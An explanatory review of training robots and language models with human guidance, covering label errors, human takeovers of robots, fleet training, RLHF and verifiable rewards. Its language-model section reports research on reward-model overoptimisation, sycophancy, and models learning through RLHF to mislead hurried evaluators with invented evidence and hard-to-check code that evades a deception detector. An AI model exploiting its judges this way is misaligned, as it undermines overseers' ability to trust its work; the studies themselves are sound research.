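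Collecting more labels makes up for trainers' errors only if trainers are wrong less than half the time on each question. Suppose every question has a clear answer and trainers are wrong 20 per cent of the time overall. If the errors are spread evenly, trainers choose the better answer four times out of five on every question, and enough labels will reveal it. If trainers are instead wrong 60 per cent of the time on a third of the questions and never on the rest, the overall rate is still 20 per cent, but most labels on that third will favour the worse answer, however many the researchers collect. Xu and colleagues' training method reverses what the model learns from a label when it estimates an error rate above 50 per cent and the model isn't already confident. This works only if the method can identify such questions from the features.

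Gao and colleagues compared uniform random reversals with two kinds of error that are more common on close pairs, and all three did similar harm at the same overall rate. The type of error might still matter, because in all three cases the better answer was more likely to win. The study didn't test an error that consistently favours the worse answer, such as a habit of choosing whichever answer is longer. Random reversals are the easiest errors to tolerate, so a method that copes with 30 per cent of them might fail with a much smaller share of consistent errors.

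Simulated trainers also don't tire, and their standards don't drift. *B-Pref*'s trainers are as accurate on the last question as on the first. A programmer could easily make the error rate rise during a session, but would need measurements of real trainers to know by how much. If attention fell steadily from 95 to 75 per cent and trainers answered at random whenever it lapsed, about 7.5 per cent of answers to clear questions would be wrong over the session. The results for 10 per cent suggest that this would do little harm on the button task, but could greatly lower the four-legged robot's score. If tired trainers began to favour a different kind of behaviour, the damage could not be estimated from these experiments.

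A program that uses the true reward to give feedback also makes no errors from misunderstanding the task. Simulated trainers can still be useful for comparing methods if they behave enough like people, as the one tuned on human data did in the Q-OIL study.

The need for a correct answer also limits which tasks researchers can use. The Pac-Man trainer was an agent that had learned the game without human help. Lee and colleagues chose tasks with frequent rewards and no camera images, and scored each agent against one trained directly on the true reward. Unguided agents can learn these tasks, so the experiments can show how errors weaken guidance, but not whether guidance would help an agent learn a task it couldn't learn alone.

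## Robot training at scale: longer tasks, more robots, fewer operators

A human operator can steer only one robot at a time, whereas a simulated trainer can supervise any number of agents. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks with HIL-SERL's method, and the operator controlled it for an average of 34.3 per cent of the steps. At that rate, three robots would keep one person busy the whole time, even if they never needed help at the same moment. If they needed help at random moments, two or more would need it at once 27 per cent of the time. A fleet of 96 robots would require at least 33 operators.

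Longer tasks mean more work for operators, because a robot takes longer to learn them and someone has to watch until it does. Robots may never learn some of these tasks, however much help they get.

### HIL-SERL on other people's tasks

HIL-SERL's robots succeeded in every test in the original experiments. Other groups have since used the method as a baseline on their own tasks, where it has usually done worse.

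*OHP-RL* tests HIL-SERL on three tasks of increasing difficulty. The robot has to press a bell from above without tipping it over, push a ball whose path depends on friction and on exactly where the arm touches it, and move a sandbag that changes shape in the gripper. HIL-SERL's final success rates were 98, 36 and 16 per cent, respectively. The researchers report that learning gets harder as tasks get longer, because the robot has to keep acting correctly through a longer series of uncertain contacts.

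Their experiment doesn't separate task length from other difficulties, though. A sandbag is hard to grip however long the task lasts, and the researchers also found that robots tended to do better when success was easy to recognise in the camera images. Nair and colleagues' simulated block towers are clearer evidence that length itself matters, because each extra block repeats the same kind of step.

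HIL-SERL did even worse in *ReF-HIL*, which tested it on five tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, unscrewing a bottle cap, fitting a gear, plugging a plug into a power strip, and laying two branches of a cable into their slots in a fixed order. Its best result was 16.7 per cent, on the T-shaped block, and it never completed the plug or cable task. The table compares HIL-SERL's results in four studies with those of the method each study proposed.

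| Study | Tasks | HIL-SERL's success rates | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 5 | 60–90% | 70–95% |
| *OHP-RL* | 3 | 16–98% | 68–100% |
| *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* | 4 | 0–93% | 67–100% |
| *ReF-HIL* | 5 | 0–17% | 92–100% |

Each group was comparing HIL-SERL with its own method, which it presumably had more practice using. But HIL-SERL might also have done worse because these tasks were harder. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, objects could move by up to 30 centimetres along each axis, compared with less than 10 in earlier work, and the arm could rotate freely. A space three times as wide in every direction has 27 times the volume to explore. The researchers note that tight limits on the arm's movement are crucial for training HIL-SERL efficiently.

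Training time probably matters too. Luo and colleagues trained most of their robots for one to two and a half hours, whereas Deng and colleagues allowed 40 to 65 minutes per task. Deng and colleagues' HIL-SERL robot succeeded 85 per cent of the time at fitting a memory module into its slot, a task much like one of the originals. HIL-SERL may therefore still be able to learn the tasks on which it scored low, but its perfect record clearly doesn't carry over to wider workspaces and shorter training.

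Some of the new results reverse the original ranking of methods. On the T-shaped block, HG-DAgger, which copies corrections and ignores the reward, succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for HIL-SERL. Copying gives a robot useful behaviour almost immediately. With reinforcement learning, the robot must first learn which actions lead to reward, which can take too long when the space is large and time is short.

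### Valuing the early steps

Part of the delay comes from the way reward estimates spread backwards from the end of a task. On the cable task, *ReF-HIL* tested how well two agents predicted the reward still to come at each step of a successful 57-step attempt. After about five minutes of training, the agent without the paper's value-guidance method predicted sensibly near the end but badly undervalued the earlier steps. Undervaluing those steps makes an agent less likely to repeat them, even though they lead to success.

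*ReF-HIL* addresses this with a second learner, trained on demonstrations, takeovers that ended in success, and attempts that the operator marked as unrecoverable. It estimates how much reward follows from acting roughly as a person would in each situation. The main agent is penalised if its own estimate for that action is lower, but not if it is higher. This reduced the average prediction error on the cable attempt from 0.648 to 0.136. Without it, success on the cable task fell from 95 to 46.7 per cent.

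The method also learns a "fence", a boundary around the actions people have taken in similar situations. The agent can choose whatever action it estimates to be best inside the fence, but training pushes it back towards a human-like action when it goes outside. When the researchers added a penalty for straying from the human-like action even inside the fence, the robot reached 45 per cent success on the cable task after about 70 minutes, compared with 90 per cent without the penalty. The comparison used one training run for each version.

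The fence didn't help on the gear task, where the robot did slightly better without it and finished in about half as many steps. Besides giving the usual demonstrations and corrections, the operator has to judge which situations are hopeless.

### When takeovers slow learning

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* advises against frequent takeovers, because a robot helped with every minor mistake comes to rely on that help and learns more slowly. A harder task therefore doesn't necessarily call for more corrections. HIL-SERL's reward estimates depend on what the robot experiences when it acts on its own. If the operator always catches the arm as it drifts away, the agent gets no experience of where that drift leads.

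The researchers observed this while running the experiments. They didn't train the same robot with frequent and infrequent takeovers to measure the difference. But the observation fits Harnack and colleagues' simulations, in which near-constant feedback held some agents back for a long time.

The study's method, SiLRI, adjusts how closely the robot copies the operator according to how consistent the operator is. For each situation, it estimates the operator's average action and how much the actions vary. When they vary little, as when operators pick up a decorative knot, the policy has to stay close to the average. The policy has more freedom to follow its own reward estimates when the actions vary a lot, as when operators try to hang the knot on a small hook.

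The software learns a number λ for each situation, which sets the balance between imitation and reward in training. Imitation gets λ/(1 + λ) of the weight and reward gets the rest. λ rises when the policy strays too far from the operator and falls when it is close enough. On a cabinet-opening task, the average λ soon rose above 1 and later settled at about 0.3, so the weight on imitation fell from more than half to just under a quarter.

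On the knot task, SiLRI reached a steady 100 per cent success rate after 60 minutes of training. HG-DAgger learned faster at first, but its success rate then fell to 40 per cent as clumsy corrections accumulated. HG-DAgger was also more affected by the operator's skill. A skilled and an unskilled operator each trained a robot with both methods. On average, the skilled operator needed 99 steps to position a T-shaped block and the unskilled operator needed 125. Towards the end of training, SiLRI's success rate stayed at around 74 per cent, while HG-DAgger's averaged 63 per cent, with a lower confidence limit that dropped to 40. Because only two operators took part, this is weak evidence about operators in general.

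*OHP-RL* tolerates rough corrections in a different way. At each takeover, it records the person's action and the action the robot was about to take, and training pulls the policy towards the first and away from the second. The pull is stronger where the agent's current estimates still rate the person's action above the robot's own, and training drives it towards zero in situations without takeovers.

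In one test on the sandbag task, the operator only moved the arm away from danger, instead of moving it to a good position for continuing. Moving an arm to safety is easier than placing it well, so a method that can learn from such corrections makes the operator's job easier. But with these corrections, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66 to 30 per cent and OHP-RL's from 68 to 52 per cent.

### Taking over a humanoid

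A 3D mouse is enough to nudge a robot arm, but taking over a humanoid robot with jointed hands is much harder. In *ROVE* (2026), it takes two people. A supervisor pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset that shows the robot's camera view, matches the robot's body and hand pose as closely as possible. The supervisor then hands over control, and the robot follows the second person's movements.

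After taking over, even highly skilled operators pulled the hand back, hesitated or spent time getting used to the robot's posture before making progress. The researchers call this the adaptation stage. A robot that copies the whole takeover learns the hesitation too. On both of their tasks, putting bread in a toaster and erasing marks from a whiteboard, HG-DAgger performed worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and the robots it trained often hesitated.

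ROVE gives each step a reward of −1 and adds a 500-point penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. The total reward still to come is therefore very low throughout the failed attempt and the hesitation, then jumps once the real recovery begins. This lets the software distinguish a useful correction from an awkward start, even though the same person made both.

The estimates are also deliberately optimistic. If half of the operators' recoveries from the same situation take 100 steps and half take 300, the average total is −200. When results above the estimate count nine times as much as results below it, the estimate is −120, close to the better recovery. The critic, the network that makes these estimates, also learns from videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands, which show recoveries that the robot has rarely experienced. ROVE then labels as good the 30 per cent of actions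 that most improve on the estimate, trains the policy to distinguish them from the rest, and steers it towards the good ones when it acts.

Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent with the toaster. Each whiteboard figure comes from 20 trials and each toaster figure from 30. In another version of the whiteboard test, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65 to 50 per cent, a difference of only three trials. Better software can therefore make some use of poor takeovers, but each robot still occupies two people whenever it needs help.

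### Letting software take over

Deng and colleagues have software do most of the rescuing. Their system, UniIntervene, monitors the robot and estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. At each step it predicts what the scene will look like after the robot's next action and scores the predicted scene, because it is hard to tell from a single camera image whether an action will help.

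To decide when a robot needs rescuing, the software adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, with older steps counting for less. It then multiplies the sum by the distance left to completion, so the same stall counts seven times as much at 30 per cent progress as at 90 per cent. A low score alone doesn't trigger a rescue, because a robot often makes no visible progress while it lines up a part. The method resembles SPARQ's rule of asking for help when progress stops, and it fits the Q-OIL study's finding that people mostly take over after a robot has stalled or lost ground.

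The software also stores past situations in which a person stepped in, each paired with a good situation that the robot reached later in the same attempt. When the robot gets stuck, the software finds the most similar stored case and uses the good situation paired with it as a target. A separate policy, trained to copy the recorded recoveries, moves the arm there, and then the main policy resumes.

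With this system, human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent of steps. The average success rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent, a relative increase that Deng and colleagues report as 8.6 per cent. With 20 tests per task, that difference could be due to chance. Another system, which stepped in when it predicted a failure, reduced human control to 24.6 per cent of steps and had an average success rate of 77 per cent.

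If each robot needed an operator at the controls 14.6 per cent of the time, two or more of three robots would need one at once 6 per cent of the time, and a fleet of 96 would need at least 14 operators instead of 33. In practice the fleet would need more, because these figures count only time at the controls, and people also have to watch for rare or dangerous failures. The software's memory depends on earlier human takeovers, so it may be least useful when a robot fails in a new way. The experiments used only one robot at a time and didn't test how many robots one person could supervise with the system.

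### A fleet of 96 robots

Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, went further by removing takeovers from the last stage of training altogether. They used two-armed robots of the same model, up to 96 at once, and five tasks:

- putting two roses and a leaf in a vase;
- folding a T-shirt;
- plugging in a charger, unplugging the cable from a phone and putting the phone in its place;
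- fixing two screws into a stool with a screwdriver;
- packing a phone, its case, a manual, a cable and a charger into a box and closing the lid.

Packing the phone takes two to three minutes and has ten steps that the robot must complete in order. An error in an early step can spoil a later one. A typical attempt contains about 3,500 commands to the arms. The policy plans one second of commands at a time, so an attempt involves around 120 decisions, about four times as many as the plug insertion.

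The researchers started with π₀, a general-purpose robot model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and trained it to copy demonstrations of each task. They then ran HG-DAgger on several robots at once and used all the corrections to train one shared policy. They left out the beginning of each takeover to reduce the effect of hesitation.

In the last stage, the robots practised alone, without further human demonstrations or corrections, and a method called FERT trained the shared policy on their successful attempts. The researchers tested every policy 120 times on two robots that had taken no part in training. The table also includes results from six people who operated the robots remotely and each made 20 attempts per task.

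| Task | Demonstrations only | After HG-DAgger | After FERT | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Phone charging | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Phone packing | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

### Why corrections stopped helping

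HG-DAgger produced most of the improvement, but adding robots didn't always make it better. On the flowers and the T-shirt, it improved steadily up to eight robots, the most that the researchers tried with it there. On the other tasks it levelled off or got worse:

| Robots in HG-DAgger training | Phone charging | Stool | Phone packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 59.2% | 80.0% | 32.5% |
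| 8 | 59.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 16 | not tested | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| Data from all these runs combined | 60.0% | 81.7% | 79.2% |

With one robot, the stool policy fell from 63.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent. The researchers suspect that it had learned the quirks of a single robot and a single operator. Adding a few more robots fixed the problem.

They give two possible reasons why success later levelled off: people have a limited capacity to watch robots and step in, and the data changed. They didn't vary the number of robots per operator or count the mistakes operators missed. Several operators with different habits could also have given the policy conflicting examples. On the phone-packing task, combining the data from all the runs raised success from 67.5 to 79.2 per cent, so human corrections could still improve that policy. Combining the data barely helped on the other two tasks.

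### Learning from the fleet's own successes

FERT works because a policy that sometimes succeeds already uses some methods that work better than others. Suppose a robot grips a lid on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts with the left grip and 60 per cent with the right. Its overall success rate is 75 per cent, and 60 per cent of its successes used the left grip. If it copies only its successes, it will use the left grip 60 per cent of the time and succeed 78 per cent of the time. Another round raises the success rate to 81 per cent.

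*Learning from Fleet Experience* proves that if all the successes come from the current policy, a small step towards copying them changes the policy in the direction that raises its success rate fastest. The experiment also stored successes from older versions of the policy, so the proof covers only an idealised version of the training.

FERT also uses failures to decide which successes to emphasize in training. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searches the stored successes for similar moments, comparing camera images and joint positions. It selects the ten closest matches and adds a second on either side of each. Training then draws more often on the actions in those stretches. If a robot drops the lid, for example, the policy is trained more on recordings of robots putting the lid on properly.

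Each stored action sequence has a priority that determines how often training uses it. After every search, the software multiplies all priorities by 0.88, then adds as much as 1 to each sequence that falls within a match. A new sequence starts at 0.5, so a full match raises its priority to 1.44, while an unmatched one drops to 0.44. The matched sequence is then more than three times as likely as the unmatched one to appear in training.

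Using this selection and 16 robots, FERT reached 86.7 per cent on the phone-packing task. When the software drew on all successes equally, it reached only 64.2 per cent, below the 79.2 per cent it had started from. Several other changes to the settings also left the policy worse than at the start, so the method seems to need careful tuning.

Fleet size also mattered. On phone packing, success rose from 50.8 per cent with four robots to 70.8 with eight, 86.7 with 16, 92.5 with 32, 95.0 with 64 and 98.3 with 96. On all five tasks, the smallest fleet tested ended up performing worse than its starting policy, although on three of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a few robots don't collect enough varied successes to match the failures they encounter.

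Each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so 96 robots collected about six times as much experience as 16. The experiment can't show whether 16 robots would do as well as 96 if they practised six times as long.

### How much human help FERT still needs

FERT started from the policy that human corrections had produced, so the results don't show that it could replace those corrections. After training on demonstrations alone, the phone-packing policy succeeded in only two of 120 tests, which would have left FERT very few successes to copy. HG-DAgger's data for that task contained 978 successful attempts. A person was in control for 58.4 per cent of the recording, or roughly 19 hours at about two minutes an attempt.

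Human corrections could still save a lot of robot time. The researchers also trained a single robot from the same starting policy with RLT, a method that learns small adjustments to the model's movements from reward and human corrections. On phone packing, RLT reached 85 per cent after about 40 attempts, with a person in control for around 40 per cent of the steps. FERT needed 16 robots to match that, and at the rate of the 96-robot run they would have made about 1,600 attempts. On the stool, RLT made no progress after about 100 attempts, even with a person in control for 80 per cent of the steps.

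FERT's policies beat the average human operator on every task, but the operators varied widely. On phone packing, one operator succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, while two others each succeeded in 19, or 95 per cent, close to the robots' 98.3 per cent. The operators worked by remote control, so their results don't show how well a person packs a phone by hand.

In the 96-robot run, the robots made 9,834 attempts over nearly seven hours, excluding the lunch break. A fault stopped at least one robot every 22 minutes on average. The software restarted only the affected robots, and the fleet lost 1.3 per cent of its time to faults. The researchers estimate that it would have lost almost 19 per cent if each fault had required a five-minute restart of the whole fleet.

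People spent the day monitoring safety, labelling each attempt as a success or a failure, and resetting the scene for the next one. This takes less skill than steering a robot through a bad grip, but mistakes still matter because the policy copies whatever a person labels as a success. The fleet finished an attempt every 2.5 seconds, so if labelling and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, the work would have kept 12 people constantly busy.

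That work grows in proportion to the number of robots. Deng and colleagues mention earlier methods that reduce it by training robots on pairs of opposite tasks. For example, unpacking a box would set up the next attempt at packing it, but the 96 robots learned only to pack.

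## When the work is too hard for the trainer to judge: language models

The largest use of human guidance is in training language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their tasks are demanding mainly because the results are hard to judge. A trainer can see at a glance whether a robot has closed the lid of a box, but checking whether a summary of a long contract leaves out something important can take hours, and a bad summary may read as smoothly as a good one.

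The horizon is also long, since every token is a decision and an answer may contain thousands of tokens. But the trainer can judge the finished answer instead of guiding each decision. Those judgments are enough to train a reward model, so the main question is whether they are right.

### Imitation, then comparison

The first stage of training, called pretraining, is behaviour cloning on a very large scale. The model learns to predict each token of human writing from the tokens before it. This writing demonstrates grammar, arithmetic, programming and much else, although the people who wrote it weren't trying to train anything. A pretrained model therefore begins reinforcement learning with sensible attempts, whereas an untrained robot arm begins with random movements.

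The second stage usually follows the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote or checked example answers, and the model learned to copy them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and the language model was then trained to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons.

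However, preference is only a proxy for quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three scores for an answer: its true quality, a person's judgement of it, and the reward model's prediction of that judgement. Training raises the prediction directly, but it raises the true quality only to the extent that the prediction matches the person's judgement and that judgement matches the true quality.

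### Practising too long against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a reward model's scores can diverge from its trainer's in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the trainer and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

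The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model rates highest. If the reward model overrates some answers, a larger n makes it more likely that one of them wins. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gain in true score roughly follows

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which here equals log n − (n − 1)/n.) The number α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β how soon the reward model's errors undo the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example:

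| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing from six, although the reward model's score would rise steadily. For reinforcement learning, the formula has β log d in place of βd, and the true score again rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. The common precaution of penalizing the model for straying from its original version had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier.

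The trainer in these experiments labelled consistently and never got tired, so careful labelling alone can't prevent overoptimisation. Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that this almost eliminated the problem when choosing among finished answers, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. But in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that reward models often shared errors, which the language model could still exploit. Combining reward models, like combining human trainers, therefore helps only if they make different mistakes.

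### Answers that only look right

Wen and colleagues studied the gap between human judgement and the truth by testing real people on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

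The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments or one that had learned from users' votes between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated how the students tested programs. The students typically tried two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another.

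The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which:

| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from chatbot votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
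| All verdicts that were mistaken, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, though these figures are often quoted as per cent. In relative terms, both rates rose by about 60 per cent.

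The answers became harder to judge after training. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to follow, and its faulty programs often passed every test the programmers thought of. Tiredness or carelessness is unlikely to explain the errors, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

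More evaluators could make this worse, because a majority vote will usually approve an error that misleads most people. If every wrong answer fooled each evaluator independently, with the probabilities in the first column, a majority of five would have approved 33 per cent of wrong answers before training and 77 per cent afterwards.

The reading result has a weakness, though. Wen and colleagues list only the question and its two possible answers as the model's training input, not the passage. A typical passage of 5,000 tokens would not have fit in Llama 2's context window, which holds only 4,096. Without the whole passage, the model had little chance of becoming more accurate, so training may have been able to improve little except its arguments. A model given the full passage might learn to answer correctly as well as argue persuasively.

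A further experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for true correctness and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased far less than before, so the models were capable of some improvement that the flawed reward had failed to produce. The programming experiment doesn't have the missing-passage problem, but it used ten evaluators and a reward that no person gave directly. Together, the experiments are good evidence that training can teach models to exploit a hurried judge, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in commercial systems.

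*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier findings that evaluators tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes makes models agree with users at the expense of truth. A related problem appeared outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

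### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, software can sometimes judge the work instead of the trainer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this approach for the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company gave a pretrained model problems with known answers and rewarded it when its final answer matched or its program passed the tests. It also rewarded the model for writing its reasoning in a set format. DeepSeek did not train the first version, R1-Zero, on worked examples of reasoning between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

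For each problem the model makes a group of attempts. The training method compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group by computing

(r − group average) / group standard deviation.

It then makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If four of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing about correctness from the group. This is the sparse-reward problem again, and pretraining solves it on many tasks by making some early attempts succeed.

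R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its answers also grew longer as it learned to check and revise its work. DeepSeek had avoided reward models for these problems because it found that, over long training, the language model tends to exploit the reward model's errors.

R1-Zero was trained without a human judge, but it still depended on human work. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had already learned from a vast amount of human text, including mathematics and code. People had also written the problems, answers and tests. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added some worked examples when it trained the final R1 model. It also went back to using reward models for qualities such as helpfulness.

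Automatic checks remove fatigue and inconsistency, but someone still has to decide what to test, and the tests can be too weak. Wen and colleagues used an automatic reward for passing two easy tests, and the model learned to write programs that fooled people. Programs that passed the full set, 34 tests on average, were much more likely to be correct.

### Did the pretrained model already know?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues questioned how much such training adds. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and often solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

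Suppose, for example, that a pretrained model solves each of ten problems on 10 per cent of its attempts. With 100 attempts per problem it will almost certainly solve all ten, since the chance of failing every attempt at a given problem is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Suppose that after training it solves seven of the problems every time and the other three never. The share of problems it solves on one attempt has risen from 10 to 70 per cent, but the share it solves within 100 attempts has fallen from nearly 100 to 70 per cent.

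*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from bringing out abilities the model already had. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so the result is stronger evidence about Qwen than about reinforcement learning in general.

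Critics of Yue and colleagues' conclusion raised two main objections. One is that a model can reach a right answer without sound reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63 per cent chance of hitting it at least once in 1,000 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer were right, and on that measure the trained models kept an advantage even with many attempts.

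The other objection is that the training had been too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Its models first learned simple text operations, and reinforcement learning then taught them to combine these, including in longer combinations than any they had practised.

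These results are evidence that training can take a model beyond what it could do when pretrained, although short training often does little more than make existing abilities reliable. The difference between gaining a new ability and making an old one reliable matters less in practice for long tasks. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It can arguably do the task already, but it would complete it only about once in 1.4 billion attempts, which is too rarely to be useful. If training raises the success rate per step to 99.5 per cent, the model completes the task 37 per cent of the time.

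Yue and colleagues also found that a pretrained model could gain new reasoning patterns by learning from a stronger model's worked solutions, but not through the reinforcement learning they tested. Demonstrations may therefore still help with problems that the model fails every time.

### Critics for the trainer

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers have tried to help people judge more accurately. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw its criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who did not.

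McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did the same for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described them, which gave the researchers known errors for training and testing a critic model. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's criticisms to human reviewers' 63 per cent of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

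False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose one program in ten is faulty, and a critic objects to 80 per cent of faulty programs and 20 per cent of sound ones. In 100 programs, it objects to eight faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so more than two-thirds of its objections are wrong. A reviewer who checks each objection carefully benefits from the critic, but a hurried reviewer may reject good work or start ignoring the objections.

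In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this on reading questions from the collection Wen and colleagues used. The judges couldn't see the passage, but the debaters could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. An earlier experiment by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), with short written debates and a time limit, found no benefit, so the format evidently matters.

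Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help don't test it on the subtle, misleading errors that training for human approval may produce. They tested one alternative to human review, a detector that looks for signs of error in the model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than chance on the model Wen and colleagues trained.

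### Work that takes an expert days

Meanwhile, the tasks have become much longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work rather than decisions per attempt. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and were doubling about every 3.6 months.

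Checking such work by hand would be very slow. If reviewing a 27-hour task took only a tenth as long as doing it, each judgement would take 2.7 hours. Judging 33,000 results, one for each prompt whose outputs Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked, would then take about 50 years of full-time work, compared with less than a year at three minutes each. Even if the reviewer never tired, a developer would have to settle for fewer judgements, hastier ones or an automatic check.

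METR's figure applies to tasks that can be checked automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's earlier tasks were unrealistic partly because automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where correctness is hard to verify.

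OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for real work inside the company. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. The two- to eight-hour tasks are far shorter than 27 hours, yet the agents still failed more than half of them. The models and tasks differ from METR's, so the gap can't be attributed to judgement alone.

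METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Such ratings depend on the experts who give them, who may disagree.

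### When the experts disagree

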